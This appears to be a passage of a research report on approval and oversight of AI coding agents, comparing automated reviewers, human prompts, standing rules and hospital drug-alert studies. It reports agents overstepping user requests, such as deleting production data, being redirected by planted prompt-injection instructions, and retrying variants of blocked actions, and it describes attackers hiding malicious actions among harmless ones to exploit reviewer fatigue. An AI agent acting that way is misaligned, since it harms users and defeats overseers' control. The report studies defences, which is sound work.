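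An evaluation commissioned by Anthropic tested Claude Code and Codex on the same 72 scenarios, ten times each, with planted instructions meant to redirect the agent. With Claude Code's reviewer on, no attack succeeded against three Claude models. Codex's reviewer cut the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. These results are weak evidence about which reviewer is better, because attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without a reviewer, which left almost nothing to catch. OpenAI also released a new version of Codex's reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

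### Blocking an action or asking about it

A reviewer that blocks an action makes the decision itself. A reviewer that asks passes the decision to a person.

| | If the reviewer blocks | If the reviewer asks |
|---|---|---|
| The action is harmless | The agent looks for another route | The work waits for an answer |
| The action is dangerous | It doesn't run | It runs if the person approves it |
| Only the user knows whether it is authorised | It stays blocked until the user says so | The user can settle it at once |

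If a reviewer has already recognised an action as dangerous, asking a person to approve it can be less safe than blocking it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown. Replacing every block with a prompt could therefore let through most of the actions it would have stopped, unless people read rare prompts much more carefully than frequent ones.

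Blocking also suits unattended work, because a mistaken block might delay an overnight agent by only a minute, while a question would wait until morning. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all return the reason for a block to the agent, which can then try something safer. At OpenAI, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials.

Asking is better when only the user knows the missing fact. A reviewer may be certain that a command deletes a table but unable to tell whether the developer wants it deleted. Most of the misses Anthropic examined involved this kind of confusion about consent, so an "unsure" answer like Kiro's seems appropriate. But it works only if the model can detect its own uncertainty, and in those misses the reviewer had found something that looked like consent.

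Users can approve some blocked actions afterwards. In Claude Code, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough unless it also names the branch. This permission normally covers one action. In Codex, the user can pick a denied action from a list and allow one retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can deny it again if company policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

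Anthropic's documentation divides the reviewer's rules into hard and soft ones. A specific instruction from the user can override a soft rule, such as the one against force-pushing, but not the hard rule against sending private data out of the company. A user who wants to send it anyway has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

Limits on repeated blocks stop an agent from trying variations of a blocked action until one gets through. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code and Kiro go back to prompting the user. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials, or after ten in its last 50 reviews.

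### Reviewing effects instead of text

A reviewer that reads only the conversation and the command can't determine what `make clean` will delete. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called Caper that first runs the command in a sandbox it can roll back. Caper records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which network connections it attempted. A model compares this record with the user's request. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. If the model blocks it, Caper rolls back the sandbox and gives the agent the reason.

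The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems, including Claude Code's automatic mode, on 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to harm.

| System | Tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% |
| Claude Code's automatic mode | 14.8% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% |

The automatic mode's improvement is disappointingly small, but these figures don't measure the product that most customers use. The researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer. The run without approval also used different surrounding software. The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which differ only in approval method.

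The choice of agent mattered more than the choice of reviewer. With no approval, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of the tasks, while GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 19.7% of the same tasks.

In a second test, the harm came from a project tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks was paired with a safe task that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without a record of effects, Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks. With the record, it blocked 1.0%, and harm on the dangerous tasks fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. A stricter reviewer working from the text alone could have prevented more harm only by blocking more of the safe tasks.

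Running a command in a sandbox first is safe only if its effects stay there, so Caper cuts off the network. In the payment example, the attempt to delete the shared table would fail, and the record would show an attempted connection to another machine but no missing table. The reviewer would still have to judge from the command and the request whether to let the command run for real.

### What people should still review themselves

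Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) even in automatic mode. The company calls that mode an improvement for people who had been skipping all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. Wu, Chen and colleagues also recommend human review of high-stakes actions alongside their own system.

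The arithmetic supports them when the possible loss is large. Suppose a production change has a 1% chance of being seriously wrong and would then cost $1 million, and that the automated reviewer misses 17% of such errors. The expected loss that remains is:

0.01 × 0.17 × $1,000,000 = $1,700

Ten minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs about $17, and the review is worth it if it catches more than 1% of the errors that the automated reviewer missed. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall. Even among the 116 that the automated reviewer let through, they caught 6, or about 5%. If the possible loss were $10,000, the remaining expected loss would be $17, and the engineer would have to catch every error to break even.

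Bengio and colleagues suggest relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. This works well for frequent, minor actions, but a track record builds slowly when actions are less frequent. It takes about 3,000 actions without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. A team that makes five production changes a week would need more than 11 years to reach that number, and the agent, the reviewer and the infrastructure would all change in the meantime.

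Companies can keep a person involved without returning to constant prompts. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule takes effect before the automated reviewer and forces a prompt even in automatic mode. These rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same operation when it is written differently. A login that can't change production systems is a firmer limit because it applies however the agent writes the command.

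Companies should also specify which of their systems are sensitive. Otherwise, Claude Code's reviewer relies on clues such as "prod" in a server's name. A live database called `orders-main` would then get less protection than one called `orders-prod`.

When a request reaches a person, AWS recommends showing the proposed action, its likely impact, the task history and the agent's reasoning. I would put the reasoning last or leave it out, for the same reason Anthropic hides it from its automated reviewer. AWS also recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second person or the system falls back to a safe default. For the deleted table, the safe default would be to leave the table in place until somebody who knew the database answered.

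## Results when only some actions reach a person

The usual argument for screening actions by risk is that people will make better decisions if they get fewer prompts. In their survey of agent products and research systems, Wang and colleagues found that screening was the only approach claimed to provide both strong security and little fatigue. But screening also hides some harmful actions from the person, so it stops more harm than asking about everything only if people's decisions improve enough to make up for the harmful actions they never see.

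### How much better people have to be

Suppose that a filter forwards a share *r* of harmful actions to a person, who catches a share *f* of those. Together they stop *r* × *f* of all harmful actions. If the same person would have caught a share *k* when asked about everything, flagging stops more harm when:

*r* × *f* > *k*, or equivalently *f* > *k* / *r*

Published figures from Anthropic give a rough threshold. The company's automated reviewer caught 83% of real cases of overreach, and testers who saw every prompt caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. With *r* = 0.83, *f* would have to exceed 0.136 / 0.83, or about 16.4%, which is about 1.2 times the share that testers caught when they saw every prompt.

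Reducing fatigue might barely make a filter better than asking about everything. The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session. If a filter kept everyone that fresh and changed nothing else, the filter and the people together would stop 0.83 × 17%, or 14.1%, compared with 13.6% for asking about everything. For a large benefit, people would have to read a few suspicious requests quite differently from a stream of harmless ones.

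The two figures come from different datasets. Because the 83% is based on only 52 actions, the true threshold for *f* could be anywhere from about 14.9% to 19.4%. The automated reviewer caught 89% of the commands planted for the testers, which gives a threshold of 15.3%.

People who already review carefully have more to lose from a filter:

| Reviewers | Caught when they saw everything | Needed with a filter that forwards 83% |
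|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 16.4% |
| Invoice volunteers with short descriptions | 45% | 54% |
| Players of Wauters's game | about 67% | about 80% |
| Anyone who catches more than 83% | more than 83% | Impossible |

The break-even test leaves out automatic blocks. Claude Code's reviewer normally blocks the actions it flags, so it stops 83% of overreach whatever the value of *f*. The test therefore applies to products that ask a person about flagged actions, and to the unclear cases that a blocking reviewer passes on to a person.

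Sending people fewer approval prompts also gives them time to examine more evidence for each one. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, volunteers caught 75.8% of violations when they saw linked evidence, but took about twice as long per decision as with short descriptions. A filter that removed half the prompts would make up for the extra time. In a separate test, the study's monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, or 89%. If the monitor chose which actions the volunteers reviewed with linked evidence, together they would stop about 68% of violations at those rates, compared with the 45% that volunteers caught with short descriptions. The improvement would come from the linked evidence, though, since showing it for every action would stop 75.8%.

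### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the claim with a simulated reviewer who at first catches every dangerous action. After a set number of reviews, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. A filter scores the risk of 125 actions, mostly hard cases, and sends the reviewer those above a threshold.

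| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if it asks about all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, sending every action to a person for approval is less safe than sending roughly two thirds of them. An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. When the filter sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 harmless actions was enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

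Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue and aren't findings about real people. The starting point matters most. A reviewer who starts at 100% can decline a lot, so preventing fatigue is valuable, whereas Anthropic's testers started at about 17% and had much less room to decline.

The value of *r* also depends on who decides what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. It labeled 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one.

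### Ten prompts instead of 18

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 scripted actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

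One group answered a prompt for every action. A second group answered prompts only for the 10 actions a model had flagged beforehand. A third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, covering spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information. For each kind of action, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first, or never do it.

| | Every action | Flagged actions | Standing rules |
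|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s, including writing the rules |

Comparing the first two groups most directly tests whether fewer prompts improve decisions. The model flagged all 7 overreach actions, so *r* was 1 and the filter hid no harmful actions. Overreach made up 70% of the second group's prompts, compared with 39% of the first group's, but the second group still blocked slightly less of it.

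Yan doesn't report a statistical test of that difference. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent puts it between 14 percentage points against flagging and 3 points in its favour. The true range is wider, because each person made several decisions. The study therefore provides no evidence that fewer prompts helped, but it doesn't show that they hurt.

People in the flagged group spent an average of 12 seconds per prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the group that saw everything. The filter had removed eight prompts about routine actions, such as checking the travel time to the airport. The flagged group may have read more carefully, but the missing prompts would explain the whole difference if people needed just under 3 seconds for each.

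Approving overreach wasn't always a mistake. Yan counted any action the assigned tasks didn't call for as overreach, even one the participant might welcome. Most people in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which is unlikely to do harm. Excluding that action, the first group blocked 68% of overreach and the second blocked 60%.

The session was probably too short to test whether a filter reduces fatigue. The whole study took participants about 11 minutes, including questionnaires, and nobody answered more than 18 prompts about the assistant's actions, whereas Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more. The overreach also wasn't rare, and no real money or private messages were at stake. A better test would randomly assign people to many or few prompts over several hours of work, with the same rare harmful requests in both groups.

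### Why most of the rules said "ask"

The group that wrote standing rules did worst, mainly because few of the rules settled anything in advance. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules (81%) to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow".

The broad categories explain many of these choices. A person who wants the assistant to pay for an airport ride but not for a lounge pass can't express that with one rule about spending, because "allow" would permit both and "never" would block both. Before writing the rules, participants had judged two examples in each category. They gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of the 140 cases, and in 53 of those they chose an "ask" rule.

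Others wanted to be consulted. In 52 cases, participants answered "ask" to both examples, and in nearly all of these they then chose "ask" as the rule. When they answered "allow" to both or "never" to both, they chose the matching rule in only 11 of 22 cases. Yan didn't collect people's reasons, but "ask" may have seemed like a cautious choice they wouldn't regret, since they couldn't know what the assistant would propose.

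In one category, "never" would have worked perfectly. Every attempt to access private information was overreach, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

Participants approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions (67%) that reached them through "ask" rules, while the people who saw every action approved only 40%. If the rule writers had refused prompts as often as that group, their refusals and "never" rules together would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly the same share as asking about every action.

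It isn't clear why they approved so much more. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, so the count partly left out the strictest participants. That can't fully explain the difference, because the approval rate would still be 58% if all 31 automatic blocks counted as refusals. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control.

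Yan later added participants only to the group with rules, which could have biased the comparison. Among participants who joined earlier, the gap between this group and the one that saw everything was somewhat larger (25 percentage points after adjustment, compared with 20 in the full sample).

A working product would also have to decide which rule applies to each tool. Yan built a classifier for this and tested it separately. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses to 11%, but the classifier then stopped or queried 7% of the harmless tools.

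The participants' results don't include these errors, because Yan checked and fixed the category of every action in advance. If the classifier had let through 14% of the overreach that the rules blocked, the protection standing rules gave would have fallen from 39.6% to about 34%.

### Harm in real coding sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with automated review in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

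Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database. The figure for sessions with the automated reviewer was 2.4%. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These percentages apply only to flagged sessions. To compare all sessions, we would also need to know how often the safety systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged sessions with automated review more than 2.6 times as often as the others, those sessions would have had more detected harm overall, despite the lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates, the number of sessions or a margin of error.

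The users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so their tasks and experience may have differed. Some of the harm in manual mode may also have come from commands that nobody saw, because Claude Code applies users' broadest "allow" rules in that mode but ignores them during automated review.

The model's grading adds another uncertainty. The model had to judge whether an action went beyond the user's request, and Anthropic's automated reviewer made most of its examined mistakes on the same judgment. Anthropic doesn't say how often the model's grades matched those of human graders.

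The comparison still gives some support for replacing manual approval, as people use it in practice, with automated review. It provides little evidence about whether people answer better when they see fewer prompts, because the automated reviewer blocks most flagged actions itself.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a doctor orders a drug, the ordering software can warn that the drug interacts dangerously with another one the patient takes. Doctors override most of these alerts, so some hospitals have removed the less serious ones or made the serious ones harder to dismiss.

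*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect drug interactions. Only one presented alerts differently according to their severity. Across 71,350 alerts from 2004 and 2005, clinicians complied with 29% at that centre and 10% at the other.

For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100% at the tiered hospital and 34% at the other. The 100% isn't evidence that clinicians paid attention, because the tiered hospital's software automatically blocked those orders. These alerts made up only 0.2% of the total, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin’ the Web* (2009).

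The moderately severe alerts are more informative, and their rates were also 29% and 10%. A presentation slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that fewer interruptions reduced alert fatigue. That may be right, but the hospitals could have differed in other ways, and the study didn't measure whether patients fared better.

A later study examined one hospital before and after a change. Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied a Baltimore hospital that removed its intermediate alerts about drug interactions and kept the severe ones. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. To see how clinicians responded to each type, the researchers looked at orders with only one alert:

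| Type of alert | Accepted in the five months before | Accepted in the five months after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but clinicians may not have become more attentive. They may always have accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones. With about as many severe alerts in both periods, the overall rate before the change would then have been 2.1%, which is what the hospital recorded. Removing the intermediate alerts would have raised the rate to 3.9% even if nobody changed their behaviour. Knight and colleagues couldn't rule this out because their earlier data didn't separate the two severity levels.

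The other alerts are a better test of fatigue, since the hospital hadn't changed the rules for triggering them. Acceptance of allergy alerts fell and acceptance of duplicate alerts stayed the same, though both should have risen if fewer interruptions make people more attentive. The comparison isn't perfect, because some of these alerts would previously have appeared alongside an interaction alert and been left out of the count. Still, the result doesn't support the claim that fewer prompts lead to better decisions.

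Clinicians also cancelled fewer orders in response to interaction alerts, 175 compared with 398. Whether that was a loss depends on how many of the earlier cancellations prevented harm. Knight and colleagues didn't measure patient outcomes, and they couldn't tell whether clinicians later placed the cancelled orders again.

Knight and colleagues also cite a study of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Limiting alerts to the drugs with the most obvious risk would have identified fewer than half of the patients in danger. That makes *r* less than 0.5 in the break-even test, so doctors would have to respond more than twice as well to the remaining alerts. The study also found that the remaining alerts would be no more likely to be correct than the full set.

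People may override a warning even when it is labelled severe. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists who reviewed some of these overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of blood thinners accounted for about half of all the alerts. As with permission prompts, a high override rate may mean that people are careless or that the warnings are poor.

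The most encouraging evidence comes from a trial of 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched, in a random order, to software that warned only about drug interactions with a high risk for intensive care patients. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, the change reduced the number of high-risk drug combinations that patients received by 12–14%. Staff also monitored more of the remaining combinations properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

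The trial measured more than whether doctors clicked "accept". Fewer dangerous combinations should mean less harm, though a shorter stay is only indirect evidence of that. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of fewer alerts. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before, so the new software gave their doctors more alerts. The researchers had also chosen which interactions mattered in intensive care, so the benefit may have come from better selection as much as from less fatigue.

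### What a missing flag suggests

If an agent asks about only some actions, the others usually run without review. If it flags only some parts of a finished batch, a person can still read the rest but may assume it is safe. Suppose the payment agent's pull request flags the new library version and the conversion to cents, but not the deleted check on negative amounts. The developer might study the two flagged hunks, skim the other 21, and miss a fault they would have found without any flags.

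The break-even test can include this effect. Let *u* be the share of unflagged faults that the reviewer still catches. Flags help when:

*r* × *f* + (1 − *r*) × *u* > *k*

The earlier version assumed that *u* was zero. For an example, take *k* as 44%, the share of planted defects that reviewers found in the arcade-game experiment, and suppose that they would find 60% of flagged defects. The reviewer's overall catch rate would then be:

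| Share of faults flagged | Unflagged faults get the usual attention (*u* = 44%) | Unflagged faults get less (*u* = 20%) | Nobody reads unflagged parts (*u* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 57% | 53% | 50% |
| 50% | 52% | 40% | 30% |

If the filter flags 83% of the faults, the reviewer catches more than 44% of them even without reading anything else. If it flags only half, a modest benefit can become a substantial loss because the reviewer is falsely reassured about the actions it didn't flag.

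We don't know how much false reassurance occurs in practice. Yan's study can't show it, because none of the unflagged actions was overreach. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested selective warnings on a chatbot's answers. People reported checking consequential or questionable claims more often, but direct scrutiny did not increase significantly across participants. They rated 80% of the warnings about relying on health or legal advice as helpful, but only 42% of those about the chatbot presenting itself as human-like. People may therefore like a warning without acting on it. The results don't show whether they trusted the answers without warnings too much.

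An interface can at least show that information is missing instead of presenting a clean result. The monitor in the invoice study returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete, instead of treating the action as allowed. A code review tool could similarly separate the hunks it couldn't assess from those it checked and found no problem with, though it might still put the deleted check among the hunks with no problem found.

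### Testing flags inside a batch

The first step is to measure how many important choices a filter finds in finished work. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find consequential choices an agent made without telling the user, such as filling a gap in the requirements with its own assumption, and whether they can point to the evidence. The benchmark would help estimate *r*, but measuring *f* and *u* requires people.

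*Looks Fine to Me* is a useful starting point for such an experiment. Each participant completed six programming tasks with an agent, in two rounds. Each round had one task with no defect, one with a blatant defect and one with a silent defect, which passes the visible checks, in random order. The researchers separately recorded how thorough participants thought they had been and whether they found and fixed the defect.

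A test of flags could use the same measures and show each reviewer one version of the payment upgrade, chosen at random:

| Version of the pull request | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Deleted check, no flags | The usual catch rate, *k* |
| Deleted check flagged, along with two sound hunks | The catch rate for flagged faults, *f* |
| Deleted check unflagged, three sound hunks flagged | The catch rate for unflagged faults, *u* |
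| No fault, three sound hunks flagged | How often flags cause false alarms |

The difference between the first and third versions would measure false reassurance. Both contain the same fault, so the result couldn't depend on one fault being easier to find. Measuring reviewers' confidence would show whether those who missed the fault had also become surer of their work. Eye tracking, which *Looks Fine to Me* also used, could show whether they had read the unflagged hunks.

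The experiment would need about 180 reviewers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 44% to 30%. The arcade-game study had only 14 in each group. The experiment would also have to run long enough for reviewers to learn how reliable the flags were, since someone who has seen them work 50 times may trust them more than someone seeing them for the first time.
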